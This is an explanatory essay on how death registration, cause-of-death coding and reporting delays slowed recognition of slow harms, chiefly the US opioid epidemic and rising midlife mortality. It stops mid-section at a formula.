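# How mortality statistics and surveillance gaps delay the recognition of slow harms, from opioids and drug resistance to AI

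## What must be recorded before a slow harm can be recognized?

A slow-burn harm accumulates over years, with no single event that reveals its size. Examples include deaths from opioids and from infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Public-health bodies look for such harms through surveillance, by which they mean the continuous, systematic collection and analysis of health or social data. Much of that work relies on death certificates. The question of what gets recorded, and by whom, now also arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because some of the harm from AI systems may be spread in small amounts across a very large number of people.

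The deaths from an earthquake or a plane crash fall on one day and in one place, and their cause is plain even while the toll is uncertain. Deaths from a slow harm are spread across many dates, places and doctors, and each usually has an ordinary-looking explanation. A physician who sees two such deaths in a year, where she used to see one, cannot tell a trend from chance. COVID-19 falls in between. Everyone knew early on that the disease was killing people, but official reports did not show its full toll. Governments reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths between 2020 and 2023. The World Health Organization's (WHO's) *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that 22.1 million more people died in those years than expected.

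### From a death to a known harm

There are eight steps between a death and a figure that officials accept, and a harm can be missed at any of them. Suppose small workshops across a country use a solvent that slowly damages the liver, so that workers who breathe it for ten years die of liver failure more often than other people.

1. Someone notices the event. A worker who dies at home, far from any clinic or registrar, may leave no trace outside his family.
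2. Someone records it. If the doctor writes only "liver failure" and leaves the occupation blank, no later analyst can connect the death with the workshop.
3. A coder classifies it, which means turning the doctor's words into an ICD-10 code, a code from the tenth revision of the WHO's International Classification of Diseases. The WHO treats the code for liver failure without a further cause as ill-defined, and under that code the solvent deaths mix with every other liver death whose doctor was equally brief.
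4. A statistical office counts the records. Provinces that send theirs two years late, or to another ministry, lower the total and can flatten a rise.
5. An analyst divides the count by a population. Forty deaths mean one thing among 4,000 solvent users and another among 400,000, and often nobody knows how many users there are.
6. The analyst compares the rate with a baseline, the level or trend that would have been expected without the harm. If the records begin only after the solvent came into use, the harm is already inside the baseline and nothing looks unusual.
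7. Investigators attribute the difference to a cause. They may see liver deaths rising, blame alcohol, and be partly right.
8. Somebody publishes the result. A finding that stays in the manufacturer's files informs only the manufacturer.

Losses compound across the steps, so if each of the first four keeps 80% of the solvent deaths that reach it, only 41% remain to be counted. The missing deaths are unlikely to be a random sample, because people who die far from a doctor tend to be poorer and probably work in the worst-ventilated workshops.

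### Civil registration and the death certificate

Civil registration handles the early steps for deaths. Under the United Nations definition, which the WHO's *Civil registration and vital statistics* (2024) repeats, registration must be continuous, permanent, compulsory and universal, and cover births and marriages as well as deaths. A census or a household survey can help estimate population size, but neither runs continuously or can capture every cause of death.

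A death certificate has a personal part and a medical part. The personal part gives the dead person's name, age, sex and residence, and the date and place of death. In the United States, a funeral director usually fills it in. A doctor who treated the patient normally completes the medical part. If the death was violent, sudden or unexplained, a coroner or medical examiner investigates it and completes the medical part instead.

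The medical part of a death certificate follows an international form. The certifier lists the chain of events backwards, from the condition that directly killed the patient to whatever started the chain. A separate space holds other conditions that played a part. If a woman of eighty with diabetes trips on the stairs, breaks her hip, catches pneumonia in hospital and dies, the top line reads "pneumonia", the next "hip fracture" and the lowest "fall", while diabetes goes in the separate space. The fall is the underlying cause, meaning the one condition or event judged to have started the chain leading to death. The pneumonia, fracture and diabetes are contributing causes, a term used here for any other condition or substance that the certificate names as having played a part.

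International statistics keep only a little of this information. The WHO's Mortality Database classifies each death by its underlying cause, as national authorities have coded it, so the woman's death is recorded there as a fall, and her diabetes does not appear. This works well for a harm that starts the chain of events leading to death, but poorly for drug resistance, which usually turns a treatable complication of some other illness or injury into a fatal one.

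The certifier also has to judge what caused the death, often for a patient with several diseases and sometimes without having met the patient. Our World in Data's *How are causes of death registered around the world* explains that "old age" should not be recorded as an underlying cause because it is too vague to be useful. It also notes that many deaths are registered without a cause because no health worker had cared for the person and no coroner was available to investigate. Where this happens, researchers can use a verbal autopsy, a standard interview in which relatives describe the final illness. This method produces reasonable statistics for a population but doesn't reliably identify the cause of any single death.

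### How much of the world's mortality leaves a usable record

Nearly 40% of the world's deaths go unregistered, according to a 2024 WHO fact sheet. An assessment of 164 countries found that registrars recorded 98% of deaths in the WHO's European Region and 10% in its African Region. Progress has been slow. The number of countries registering at least 75% of deaths rose from 144 in 2015 to 154 by 2020 and was the same in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Statistical Annex I and II* (2026). Sub-Saharan Africa had nine such countries in both 2015 and 2024.

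Registration is also only the start. For 2023 the WHO estimates 61 million deaths worldwide, and follows them through the records:

| Deaths in 2023 | Millions | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated total | 61 | 100% |
| Reported to the WHO with a cause | 21 | about a third |
| Reported with a detailed ICD code | 15 | about a quarter |
| Reported with a detailed and meaningful code | 12 | about a fifth |

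The largest loss of data comes before any dispute about cause-of-death codes. If about 40% of deaths still went unregistered in 2023, registrars recorded some 37 million, and around 16 million of those never reached the WHO with a cause. Some will have had no cause on the certificate. Others may be in national files that no ministry has sent on, which is a reporting failure.

These figures are partly projections. For countries that report late, the WHO extended pre-pandemic trends to 2023, and it left out countries with no data since 2019. That makes comparison with older figures risky. The WHO's *Almost half of all deaths now have a recorded cause* (2017) gave 27 million deaths with a recorded cause out of 56 million in 2015, compared with 21 million out of 61 million in 2023. The two counts may follow different rules, so the apparent fall is poor evidence that registration has got worse.

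Wealth explains much of the difference in reporting between countries. Between 2019 and 2023, 91% of high-income countries sent the WHO some cause-of-death data, while only 8% of low-income countries did. But even in high-income countries, the share of deaths given an ill-defined or unspecified code has stayed near 15% since 2000. The WHO suspects there is a limit to how far this share can fall, because very old people often die with several diseases at once, and even well-trained doctors cannot tell which one started the decline that led to death.

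### The terms of measurement

In 2005, Mathers, Ma Fat and colleagues graded the world's death data on the timeliness, completeness and coverage of registration and on the share of deaths assigned to ill-defined causes. Much the same criteria are used today, and they apply to any record of harm.

Completeness is the share of events that have reached the dataset by a given time. If 1,000 people die in a district in 2025 and 700 of their records have arrived by the following June, completeness in June is 70%. Timeliness is how soon after an event its record can be analysed. A death in January that enters the national file in September has a lag of eight months. Publishing a provisional count before all records have arrived or been finalized improves timeliness but reduces completeness. At the end of 2025, only 18% of WHO member states had submitted data on deaths in 2024, and 32% had never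 submitted cause-of-death data for any year.

Specificity is how precisely a record names the cause of death. "Heroin poisoning" is more specific than "drug overdose", and the difference matters a great deal in the American opioid figures. The WHO combines completeness and specificity in a measure called usability, the proportion of all deaths registered with a meaningful cause. A country that registers 90% of its deaths but gives 20% of those a vague code has a usability of 72% (0.9 × 0.8), which the WHO grades as medium.

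Completeness is the share of deaths that are registered, and calculating it requires an estimate of total deaths because nobody has a list of the unregistered ones. Karlinsky (2024), in *International completeness of death registration*, divided the number of registered deaths in each of 193 countries by the average of three international estimates of total deaths. For the United Arab Emirates in 2019, those estimates were 13,552, 20,932 and 29,113. Their average gives a completeness of 42%, but the lowest estimate would give roughly two thirds and the highest under a third. Namibia came out at 100%, which Karlinsky doubts because the country's own statistical agency expects more deaths than any of the three international sources. Using the agency's figure would reduce completeness to 76%. Underestimating a country's deaths can therefore make its registration look more complete than it is.

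A town that has recorded about 1,000 deaths every year for a decade has a baseline of 1,000 for the next year. Excess deaths are the observed deaths minus the baseline, so if the town then records 1,150 deaths, it has 150 excess deaths. This method works even when doctors have not named the right cause of death, which is how the WHO's pandemic estimate came to be three times the reported deaths. But it requires a complete count of deaths. None of the low-income countries had usable totals for the pandemic years, so the WHO had to rely on statistical models for them.

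Excess deaths are also better suited to measuring sudden harms than slow ones. For the pandemic, analysts could project expected deaths from the years before it began. If they project from ten years in which a slow harm was already growing, they will count its continued growth as expected and find no excess.

Age adjustment means recalculating a death rate as if the mix of ages had stayed the same. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people under 65 and 40 in 1,000 people over 65 die each year. If the share of older people doubles from 10% to 20%, the unadjusted rate climbs from 4.9 to 8.8 deaths per 1,000, although the risk at each age has not changed. The age-adjusted rate stays at 4.9. Age adjustment can also change how regions rank. In the WHO's pandemic figures, Europe's excess death rate drops after adjustment because its population is old, while the rates of low-income countries rise considerably.

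### Recognition, action and the claim to test

Recognition here means that experts and officials know the size of the harm, and action means anything that governments, doctors, companies or others do to reduce it. Either can happen without the other. A labour inspector may ban the solvent on suspicion after three deaths, long before anyone has calculated a death rate, or a ministry may know the toll to within a few per cent and still leave the solvent on sale. Anyone who confuses recognition with action will blame the statistics for what was really a lack of will or money.

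The claim to test is that counting a harm is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for recognizing it. Without a count, people may rightly suspect a harm, but they cannot know how large it is.

A critic could answer that this is true by definition, since nobody can know the size of a harm without measuring it. The objection is reasonable, but it leaves two questions open. The first is what kind of count is needed. Routine records may have to name the harm in each death, or a survey, a sample of hospitals or a calculation of excess deaths may be enough. The second is whether a missing count was what delayed recognition in any particular case.

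A rival explanation is that the data often exist but nobody examines them. On this view, the early steps work well enough, and the failure comes later, when an analyst divides, compares and attributes. This is most plausible in rich countries, where nearly every death is registered and most certificates carry a usable code. A harm that kills thousands of people a year in such a country probably appears in the records. It can still go unseen if the published tables split its deaths across several categories, or if no agency is responsible for looking for harms that nobody has yet named. The explanation is much weaker for the many countries that have no usable record of most deaths.

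A fair test of why recognition was delayed is whether a competent analyst could have calculated the rise from the records as they stood at a given date. If the calculation was possible and nobody did it, the delay came from inattention. If vague codes or missing deaths would have prevented it, the delay came from the records. The remedy depends on the cause, because a new data system will not help much if the old one already had the necessary data, and more analysts will not help where the certificates are blank.

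## Why did US death certificates record opioid deaths late and incompletely?

The United States registers nearly every death, so its opioid epidemic can help show whether poor records or inattention delays the recognition of a slow harm. Opioids are drugs derived from opium, such as morphine and heroin, and synthetic drugs with similar effects, such as methadone and fentanyl. Doctors prescribe many of them for pain. An overdose kills by slowing a person's breathing until it stops. *Drug and Opioid-Involved Overdose Deaths* (Scholl, Seth and colleagues, 2018) reports 70,237 drug overdose deaths in 2017, including 47,600 that involved opioids. Such deaths reach the national statistics, but their records arrive late, and many have lacked the name of the drug.

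### From the scene to the national file

Suppose a man of 42 dies alone at home in early March, and his sister finds him the next morning with a half-empty bottle of oxycodone, a prescription opioid, beside the bed. Because the death was sudden, the case goes to a medical examiner or coroner. An investigator visits the home, counts the pills and asks the sister about his health and drug use. The office may order an autopsy and send blood to a toxicology laboratory to be tested for drugs.

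The family needs a death certificate to settle his estate. The medical examiner can file one before the laboratory has finished, entering "pending investigation" as the manner of death (natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined). The state's vital records office registers the certificate and sends it to the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), part of the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). NCHS may give the record the temporary code R99, for ill-defined and unspecified causes, and the national file does not yet identify the man's death as an overdose.

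When the laboratory results arrive, the medical examiner decides which drugs contributed to the death, since only those belong on the certificate. When the blood contains several drugs, it is often impossible to tell which ones contributed, and certifiers customarily list every drug found above trace amounts. The state office then sends NCHS the new wording. NCHS replaces R99 with one code for the underlying cause and up to 20 more for contributing causes.

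Spencer and Ahmad (2016), in *Timeliness of Death Certificate Data for Mortality Surveillance and Provisional Estimates*, saw the effect of these amendments in weekly copies of the national file. Among deaths from March to July 2015, the share of records with an unknown cause peaked at 4.6% three weeks after death and fell to 0.5% after a year. Over the same year, the share coded as injuries, which include overdoses, rose from 1.7% to 7.9%, while the share coded as heart disease barely changed. The copies carried no personal identifiers, so individual records could not be traced, but the pattern is consistent with deaths of unknown cause gradually being recoded as injuries.

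*Methodological Complexities in Quantifying Rates of Fatal Opioid-Related Overdose* (Slavova, Delcher and colleagues, 2019) reports that no single agency checks the quality of the whole process of investigating and recording these deaths. The country also had no national standard for toxicology after death. The paper cites an estimate that only 75% of medical examiners and coroners always requested tests for opioids other than heroin and fentanyl. Without such a test, a death from oxycodone might never be linked to the drug.

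### How long the records take

The table gives the share of death records that NCHS could analyse 13 weeks after the death. The newer figures come from *Timeliness of Death Certificate Data by Jurisdiction and Selected Causes of Death* (Cisewski, Ahmad and Rossen, 2025).

| Cause of death | Deaths in March–July 2015 | Deaths in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 83.9% | 99.0% |
| Suicide | 77.0% | 89.1% |
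| All injuries | 68.4% | 79.3% |
| Drug overdose | 37.8% | 57.4% |

The two columns use slightly different denominators. For 2015, Spencer and Ahmad divided by the number of records on file after 52 weeks, and for 2023 Cisewski and colleagues divided by the final count. Because some overdose investigations last more than a year, the 2015 overdose figure is probably a little too high and the real improvement a little larger than it appears.

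The delay for deaths in general has almost gone, but more than 40% of overdose records are still missing after three months. Records of overdose deaths from 2023 took 33 weeks to become 95% complete, compared with 39 weeks for those from 2015. The most likely reason for the delay is toxicology testing, which electronic filing can do little to speed up. Homicides also go to a medical examiner or coroner, yet 72.6% of homicide records from 2023 were available after eight weeks, compared with 26.1% of overdose records.

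Such delays create false trends. If 2,000 people died of overdoses every week, an analyst would count 1,400 deaths for the week that ended 16 weeks ago, for which 70.0% of records have arrived, and 522 for the week that ended eight weeks ago, for which 26.1% have arrived. Deaths would seem to have fallen by 63% in two months, although nothing had changed. If deaths had instead risen by half between those weeks, to 3,000 a week, she would count 783 for the later week and still see a steep fall.

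### How NCHS adjusts the counts

CDC's *Method to Adjust Provisional Counts of Drug Overdose Deaths for Underreporting*, written when data ran to 2017, describes several defences that NCHS uses against this error. NCHS waited six months before publishing a provisional count. It also published 12-month totals, because the older months in them are almost complete. After six months, NCHS had about 83% of the overdose records for a given period of death, but 93% to 98% of those for a 12-month total.

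The remaining gap called for a statistical adjustment. Analysts compared past provisional counts with the final ones and fitted a model that predicts completeness from two things, the month in which the 12-month period ends and the percentage of all death records still pending. They then divide the reported count by the predicted completeness:

adjusted count = reported count ÷ predicted completeness

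If a state reports 940 overdose deaths and the model predicts that the count is 94% complete, the adjusted count is 1,000. Predicted completeness drops by 16.8 percentage points for each additional percentage point of death records that are pending. In the example, one more point of pending records would cut predicted completeness to 77.2% and raise the adjusted count to about 1,218.

Pending death records have such a large effect on overdose counts because overdoses are a small part of all mortality. Ruhm (2016) calculated in *Drug poisoning deaths in the United States, 1999–2012* that they made up 1.55% of US deaths in 2012. One per cent of all death records that year was therefore equal to nearly two-thirds of the overdose total, and many deaths with pending records turn out to be overdoses.

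When NCHS tested the method on the 12 months to January 2017, the adjusted counts for the country and for 29 reporting areas were within 2% of the counts available nine months later, but those for Connecticut and the District of Columbia were more than 5% too low. Some states also hold back certificates until investigations are over, so they have few pending records and the method overestimates how complete their data are. CDC therefore warned that even an adjusted count may be too low, and that only the final data, available about 11 months after the end of the year, could confirm a decline.

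When deaths from prescription opioids began to climb, analysts had to wait for annual files. NCHS started saving weekly copies of its file in 2014, and it added the contributing-cause codes, which identify the drugs, only in February 2016. In February 2007, CDC published *Unintentional poisoning deaths* (2007) using what it called the most current data. Those data ended in 2004, so a death in January 2004 appeared in this national analysis three years later.

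### Which drug the certificate names

Two sets of ICD-10 codes describe an overdose. X and Y codes give the underlying cause and the intent, and T codes identify the drugs involved.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X40–X44 | Accidental drug poisoning |
| X60–X64 | Suicide by drug poisoning |
| X85 | Homicide by drug poisoning |
| Y10–Y14 | Drug poisoning of undetermined intent |
| T40.0 | Opium |
| T40.1 | Heroin |
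| T40.2 | Other natural and semi-synthetic opioids, such as morphine, codeine, oxycodone and hydrocodone |
| T40.3 | Methadone |
| T40.4 | Other synthetic opioids, such as fentanyl |
| T40.5 | Cocaine |
| T40.6 | Other and unspecified narcotics, for words such as "opiate" |
| T50.9 | Other and unspecified drugs |

If a medical examiner writes "oxycodone intoxication" on a death certificate and ticks "accident", the death gets an X code for accidental poisoning and the drug code T40.2. If a coroner writes only "drug overdose", the death gets an X code and T50.9. Both count as overdose deaths, but only the first counts as an opioid death. T40.2 also covers hydrocodone and morphine, so an analyst who wants to know which drug was involved has to read the words on the certificate.

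The codes for intent can also make overdose counts incomplete. Counting only accidental deaths (X40–X44) misses most overdoses in Maryland, where medical examiners prefer the "undetermined" category. In *Variable Classification of Drug-Intoxication Suicides across US States*, Rockett, Hobbs and colleagues (2015) report that Maryland recorded 1.2 accidental drug deaths per 100,000 people a year in 2008–2010 and 9.9 of undetermined intent, while neighbouring Virginia recorded 6.3 and 0.3.

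### Estimating the missing drugs

Between 1999 and 2012, around a quarter of US death certificates for drug poisoning named no specific drug. Ruhm tried to estimate what was missing by comparing counties. If opioid painkillers appear on 25% of overdose certificates in counties where half the certificates name a drug, and on 40% in otherwise similar counties where four-fifths do, it is reasonable to estimate what the figure would be if every certificate named one.

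To answer this, he fitted a probit model, a kind of regression for outcomes that either happen or don't. For each death it estimates the probability that the certificate lists a given type of drug:

P = Φ(α + β × SPECIFY + γX)

SPECIFY is the share of drug deaths in the county and year whose certificates list at least one specific drug. X stands for other characteristics, including age, sex, race, education, region and day of the week. The function Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Ruhm estimated α, β and γ from the real data. He then set SPECIFY to 1 for every death, as if every certificate listed a specific drug, and averaged the new probabilities.

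In 2012, opioid painkillers were listed on the certificates for 38.6% of drug deaths (16,007), but the adjusted share was 54.3% (22,534). The unadjusted data also suggest an undercount. In the ten states that most often left the drug out, 24.7% of overdose certificates that year listed an opioid painkiller, compared with 52.1% in the eleven states that most often named it. Overall overdose death rates in the two groups were nearly the same, so painkillers are unlikely to have been only half as common in overdose deaths in the first group.

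Buchanich, Balmert and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Incomplete Death Certificates*, used a simpler calculation for accidental overdoses from 1999 to 2015. If a state had 1,000 overdose deaths in a year, 700 of them with a named drug, and 420 of those 700 involved opioids, they would assign the same share, 60%, of the 300 unspecified deaths to opioids. This would raise the state's opioid total from 420 to 600. Across all states and years, the method added potentially 70,000 opioid deaths that had already been counted as overdoses but not linked to opioids, according to UPMC (2018), the University of Pittsburgh's medical centre.

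Both methods assume that deaths with no drug specified resemble those with one, either after Ruhm's adjustments or within each state and year. Slavova and colleagues call this assumption reasonable but hard to verify. It could fail if, for example, coroners skip laboratory tests when they find a needle and a known heroin user, since the unspecified deaths would then involve more heroin and fewer pills. Correcting the counts upward seems right, because failing to name a drug can only cause an undercount, but the exact size of the correction is less certain.

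Recognizing a harm depends on the trend in deaths as well as their number. The share of drug deaths for which certificates named a specific drug barely changed, from 78.1% in 1999 to 75.8% in 2012. The published figures therefore understated opioid painkiller deaths by a similar proportion throughout, and the fourfold rise they showed, from about 4,000 deaths to 16,000, was real.

### Medical examiners and coroners

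A medical examiner is appointed and is usually a physician trained in pathology, while a coroner is usually an elected county official, often with no medical training. In Georgia in 2016, only one of the 154 coroners was a physician. Coroners tend to have less contact with toxicologists than medical examiners do, and they probably have smaller budgets for tests.

In 2008–2010, 92% of overdose certificates named a drug in states with a central medical examiner, compared with 62% in states where each county had a coroner. States with county medical examiners or a mixture of the two fell in between. The rate was highest in West Virginia, which had a central medical examiner (99.4%), and lowest in Louisiana, which had parish coroners (34.8%). The type of office does not fully explain the differences, though. Nevada's coroners named a drug in 97.7% of cases, while New Mexico's central office did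 so in only 68.7%.

In January 2014, South Carolina's vital statistics office began collecting the names of specific drugs for all deaths. Within a year, the share of overdose certificates that named a drug rose from 57.7% to 94.4%, and the recorded death rate from prescription opioids rose from 4.7 to 9.3 per 100,000. Better naming alone would have raised the rate to about 7.7 if the mix of drugs had stayed the same. Such a large increase in naming in one year suggests that many certifiers had previously known which drug was involved but had not written it down.

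The same problem distorts comparisons between states. Buchanich and colleagues found that unspecified overdose deaths ranged from fewer than 10 in Vermont to 11,152 in Pennsylvania, according to AJMC's *Opioid-Related Deaths Underestimated Because of Incomplete Reporting, Study Says*. Anyone using recorded opioid deaths to rank states by need would have ranked Pennsylvania too low.

### Heroin, morphine and fentanyl

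Some certificates name the wrong drug. The body converts heroin within minutes into 6-monoacetylmorphine, which is short-lived, and then into morphine. 6-monoacetylmorphine is good evidence of heroin, but it may have disappeared by the time of death, or the laboratory may not have tested for it. The laboratory report then lists morphine. Unless something at the scene points to heroin, the certifier may write "morphine", and NCHS will code the death as T40.2, which includes prescription painkillers, instead of T40.1, the code for heroin. Some monitoring systems combined the two drugs. In 2002, for example, the Drug Abuse Warning Network, which collected reports from medical examiners in 38 metropolitan areas, used a single "heroin/morphine" category.

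Statistics on fentanyl deaths can mislead even when the certifier names the drug correctly. Fentanyl is a very strong synthetic opioid that doctors prescribe for severe pain, often as a skin patch. Illegal laboratories also make it, and their fentanyl began reaching US drug markets in large quantities in 2013 and 2014. The molecule is the same, so a blood test does not normally show where it came from, and death statistics count both kinds under the same code, T40.4.

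CDC had long counted "prescription opioid" deaths by adding up all deaths coded T40.2, T40.3 or T40.4. When illicit fentanyl was rare, this method caused little error. By 2016, T40.4 appeared on 19,413 of the 42,249 opioid death records. Most of those 19,413 deaths probably involved illicit fentanyl, which was therefore raising the count of prescription opioid deaths.

In *Quantifying the Epidemic of Prescription Opioid Overdose Deaths* (2018), Seth, Rudd and colleagues, all CDC analysts, argued for separating prescription opioid deaths from those involving illicit fentanyl. They proposed a count without T40.4, the code for synthetic opioids other than methadone, which covers both prescribed and illicit fentanyl. About a fifth of the T40.4 deaths in 2016 also involved a prescription opioid under another code and would stay in the count. By that estimate, the revision removed some 15,000 deaths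 for 2016. However, the new definition misses some prescription opioid deaths, because it leaves out people who died from fentanyl that a doctor had prescribed. One rule also doesn't suit every state. In 2016, T40.4 accounted for less than 20% of deaths under the old definition in Nevada and Utah, and for more than 80% in New Hampshire and Massachusetts.

Peppin, Coleman and colleagues (2021), in *What Your Death Certificate Says About You May Be Wrong*, blame CDC for not correcting the error sooner. They argue that the error kept officials focused on prescribers and patients while the danger had moved to illicit drugs. They also object to CDC counting every methadone death as a death from a prescribed drug. They are right about the years after 2013, when the old count was badly inflated. But painkiller deaths rose between 1999 and 2012, before illicit fentanyl became widespread, and in that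 period the count was too low because drug names were missing from death certificates.

### Did the records delay recognition?

The rise in poisoning deaths was visible in the totals. CDC reported in 1998 that fatal poisonings had increased 25% between 1985 and 1995, and the national death rate from poisoning rose from 5.0 to 7.8 per 100,000 between 1990 and 2001. But people had long associated poisoning with children and household products. When CDC published *Unintentional Poisoning Mortality* in March 1989, the traditional goal of National Poison Prevention Week was still to protect children.

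County and state officials saw the drug problem first. King County, Washington, reported a 143% rise in opiate deaths from 1990 to 1999. North Carolina found that accidental drug deaths had risen 111% between 1997 and 2001, and Maine found an even steeper rise in drug deaths. Medical examiners' files in states with these epidemics also showed that most victims of accidental poisoning had a history of substance abuse and no prescription for the opioid that killed them, information that no ICD code conveys. By February 2001, *Time* and the *New York Times* had published articles on painkiller abuse.

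*Unintentional and Undetermined Poisoning Deaths* (Singleton, Qin and colleagues, March 2004) compared 11 states and found that death rates from accidental and undetermined poisoning had risen by an average of 145% between 1990 and 2001. The increase was greatest among people aged 45 to 54, the age group in which the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton later found rising mortality among white Americans. The report mentioned prescription opioids as a contributor in some states, but its list of the most frequently named substances began with cocaine, alcohol and heroin. It classed about half of all the drug codes as nonspecific.

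That half included T50.9, which does not identify a drug. It also included "other opioids", the category for oxycodone, hydrocodone, codeine and morphine. This category does not identify the exact drug, but it does show that the drug was an opioid, usually of a kind that doctors prescribe. The analysts grouped some of the best evidence about painkillers with a code that identifies no drug.

The first national count came from CDC's injury centre. In *Increasing deaths from opioid analgesics in the United States*, Paulozzi, Budnitz and Xi (2006) used the national file for 1999 to 2002 and grouped codes T40.2, T40.3 and T40.4 as opioid analgesics. Deaths involving these drugs rose 91% over the period, from 2,891 to 5,528, while deaths involving cocaine rose 23% and heroin 12%. By 2002 opioid painkillers were involved in more deaths than either cocaine or heroin. Sales of the painkillers, converted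 into equivalent doses of morphine, rose 76% over the same period.

Methadone allowed a sharper test, because people receive it both for pain and as a treatment for heroin addiction. Mentions of methadone on death certificates rose 213%. Sales through pharmacies and other ordinary outlets rose 175%, but distribution through addiction clinics rose only 43%. This suggested that methadone for pain caused most of the increase. The test still relied on national totals, and it could not rule out that the same people would have died from heroin or cocaine if painkillers had been harder to get.

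Missing drug names did not create this trend. The share of deaths in the study whose certificates listed only an unspecified drug grew from 22% in 1999 to 24% in 2002, so the true rise may have been a little steeper than the published one.

Before 1999, nobody could have made the same calculation from the national codes. The previous revision of the classification, ICD-9, put heroin and opioid painkillers under the same poisoning codes, so an analyst could see deaths from "opiates" climbing through the 1990s but could not tell whether a street drug or a medicine had caused them. The only way to find out would have been to collect the certificates' wording or the medical examiners' files state by state.

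ICD-10 removed that obstacle for deaths from 1999 on. That year, opioid painkillers were involved in 2,891 deaths and heroin in 1,723. Given the usual lag, the 1999 file was probably ready by 2001 or 2002, and the 2002 file was available by 2004. Paulozzi and colleagues submitted their paper in August 2005, and the journal published it in July 2006. The old codes therefore blocked the finding until about 2001, and slow annual files then delayed the evidence of a rise by up to two years. The rest of the delay was time spent on analysis and publication, or time when nobody ran the comparison.

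The rising total showed that more people were dying, but it could not replace this count. A health official who assumed that the drugs were heroin and cocaine would have called for more policing and addiction treatment, and would have had no reason to examine how doctors prescribed opioids. The Food and Drug Administration still acted on partial evidence, issuing a safety plan for prescription opioids in March 2004, two years before the national figures appeared.

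Deaths may also have caused less alarm because they rose smoothly over a long period. Jalal, Buchanich and colleagues examined 599,255 accidental drug-poisoning deaths from 1979 to 2016 and found that they followed a single exponential curve. On that view, deaths never departed from the trend set by their past growth. Paulozzi and colleagues instead dated the start of a national epidemic to the 1990s. Their figures imply that the death rate grew about 4% a year from 1979 to 1990 and about 10% a year from 1990 to 2002, which looks like a real acceleration even if the longer curve is close to exponential.

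The problem continued after the numbers were published. HealthDay's *Opiate Painkiller ODs Now Top Those for Cocaine, Heroin* (2006) reported the finding to the public on the day the paper appeared. Yet NCHS's review of the figures for 1999 to 2006, in CDC's *Increase in Fatal Poisonings Involving Opioid Analgesics in the United States, 1999-2006*, showed that deaths had risen every year. CDC noted that a midcourse review of national health goals had by then identified "a lack of recognition of the extent of the problem".

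A visible rise in poisoning deaths caused little concern in the 1990s because of inattention, but poor records explain much of the delay in identifying prescription painkillers as a national cause. The blank certificates, which have drawn the most criticism, probably delayed recognition less than the old codes did, because they lowered the count without hiding the trend. Late records mattered more once illicit fentanyl arrived, because tracking a drug that can spread through a region in months requires data that are only weeks old. NCHS's weekly file contained no drug codes until early 2016.

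### The weak points today

*Evaluation of Volume of News Reporting and Opioid-Related Deaths* reports that the share of overdose death certificates naming no specific drug fell from about 24% in 2012 to 12% in 2017. That still left roughly 8,400 deaths in 2017 with no named drug. NCHS now updates its public provisional data every week, but overdose counts are still the slowest among the major causes of death. Cisewski and colleagues warned in September 2025 that recent declines in overdose deaths may look larger than they are because records are missing.

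Cuts in staff or programmes could make the recording of opioid deaths slower or less complete at several points, and comparison with the 2023 figures could help show where. If completeness at 13 weeks fell well below 99% for all causes, the problem would probably be in state registration offices or at NCHS, because every record passes through them. If it fell only for overdoses, the problem would more likely be with medical examiners, coroners and toxicology laboratories. If there were fewer people to query vague certificates, the effect would appear later, as a rise in deaths coded T50.9.

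When the reporting system weakens, provisional counts fall, which can look like a real drop in deaths. NCHS's adjustment only partly corrects for this, because it relies on how quickly records arrived in the past. Suppose 1,000 people die and NCHS assumes that 95% of their records have arrived, but a staff shortage has cut the real figure to 85% without increasing the share marked as pending. NCHS would divide 850 by 0.95 and publish about 895 deaths, more than 10% below the true number.

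## How was the rise in midlife deaths found, and did the finding hold up?

A count of deaths from all causes avoids most of the problems with overdose death certificates, because it includes every death whatever cause the coroner records. In November 2015 Anne Case and Angus Deaton, economists at Princeton University, used such counts to argue that death rates among middle-aged white Americans had stopped falling in the late 1990s and begun to rise. The records had been public for years. Critics soon found a flaw that had exaggerated the rise, and researchers still dispute what caused it, but the contrast with death rates in other rich countries has held up.

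### What the 2015 paper measured

In *Rising morbidity and mortality in midlife among white non-Hispanic Americans*, Case and Deaton (2015) divided the number of deaths at ages 45 to 54 in each year by the number of people of those ages. They did this for white non-Hispanic Americans (white people who do not report Hispanic origin, which US statistics record separately from race), for Black non-Hispanic and Hispanic Americans, and for France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Sweden. The American death counts came from individual death records and from CDC WONDER, a public website for tabulating death certificates.

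Between 1978 and 1998, the rate for white Americans fell by 2% a year on average, the same pace as in the six other countries. After 1998 the other countries kept that pace, while the rate for white non-Hispanic Americans rose by half a percent a year. The table compares 1999 with 2013 (the 1999 rates are calculated from the 2013 rates and the changes the paper gives).

| Americans aged 45–54 | Deaths per 100,000, 1999 | Deaths per 100,000, 2013 | Change |
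|---|---|---|---|
| White non-Hispanic | 381.5 | 415.4 | +33.9 |
| Black non-Hispanic | 796.7 | 581.9 | −214.8 |
| Hispanic | 333.2 | 269.6 | −63.6 |
| White non-Hispanic, high school or less | 601.4 | 735.8 | +134.4 |
| White non-Hispanic, some college | 291.1 | 287.8 | −3.3 |
| White non-Hispanic, bachelor's degree or more | 235.1 | 178.1 | −57.0 |

The increase among white Americans occurred entirely in people with no education beyond high school, who made up about 37% of the group. In 1999 their death rate was 2.6 times that of people with a bachelor's degree, and by 2013 it was 4.1 times as high.

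Deaths from three causes rose by enough to account for the whole change. Poisoning by drugs or alcohol added 22.2 deaths per 100,000, suicide 9.5 and chronic liver disease 5.3, a total of 37.0. Case and Deaton counted poisonings of undetermined intent as well as accidental ones, which avoids the undercount in states such as Maryland. Deaths from the same three causes rose at a similar pace in every five-year age group from 30–34 to 60–64. According to the paper, they were common enough to make total mortality rise only in midlife.

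Case and Deaton also looked for signs of ill health among the living. In national surveys, the share of white non-Hispanic people aged 45 to 54 who called their health excellent or very good fell by 6.7 percentage points between 1997–1999 and 2011–2013. The share who said they were unable to work roughly doubled, to 9.2%. These surveys are a partly independent check on the death records because they do not rely on coroners, though the way people answer such questions can change.

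### Two baselines and two death tolls

According to the paper, 96,000 deaths would have been avoided from 1999 to 2013 if the death rate had stayed at its 1998 level, and 488,500 if it had kept falling by 1.8% a year, its average pace from 1979 to 1998. Both figures cover all white Americans aged 45 to 54, including Hispanics, because death records before 1989 do not include Hispanic origin.

The calculation for each year starts from one formula:

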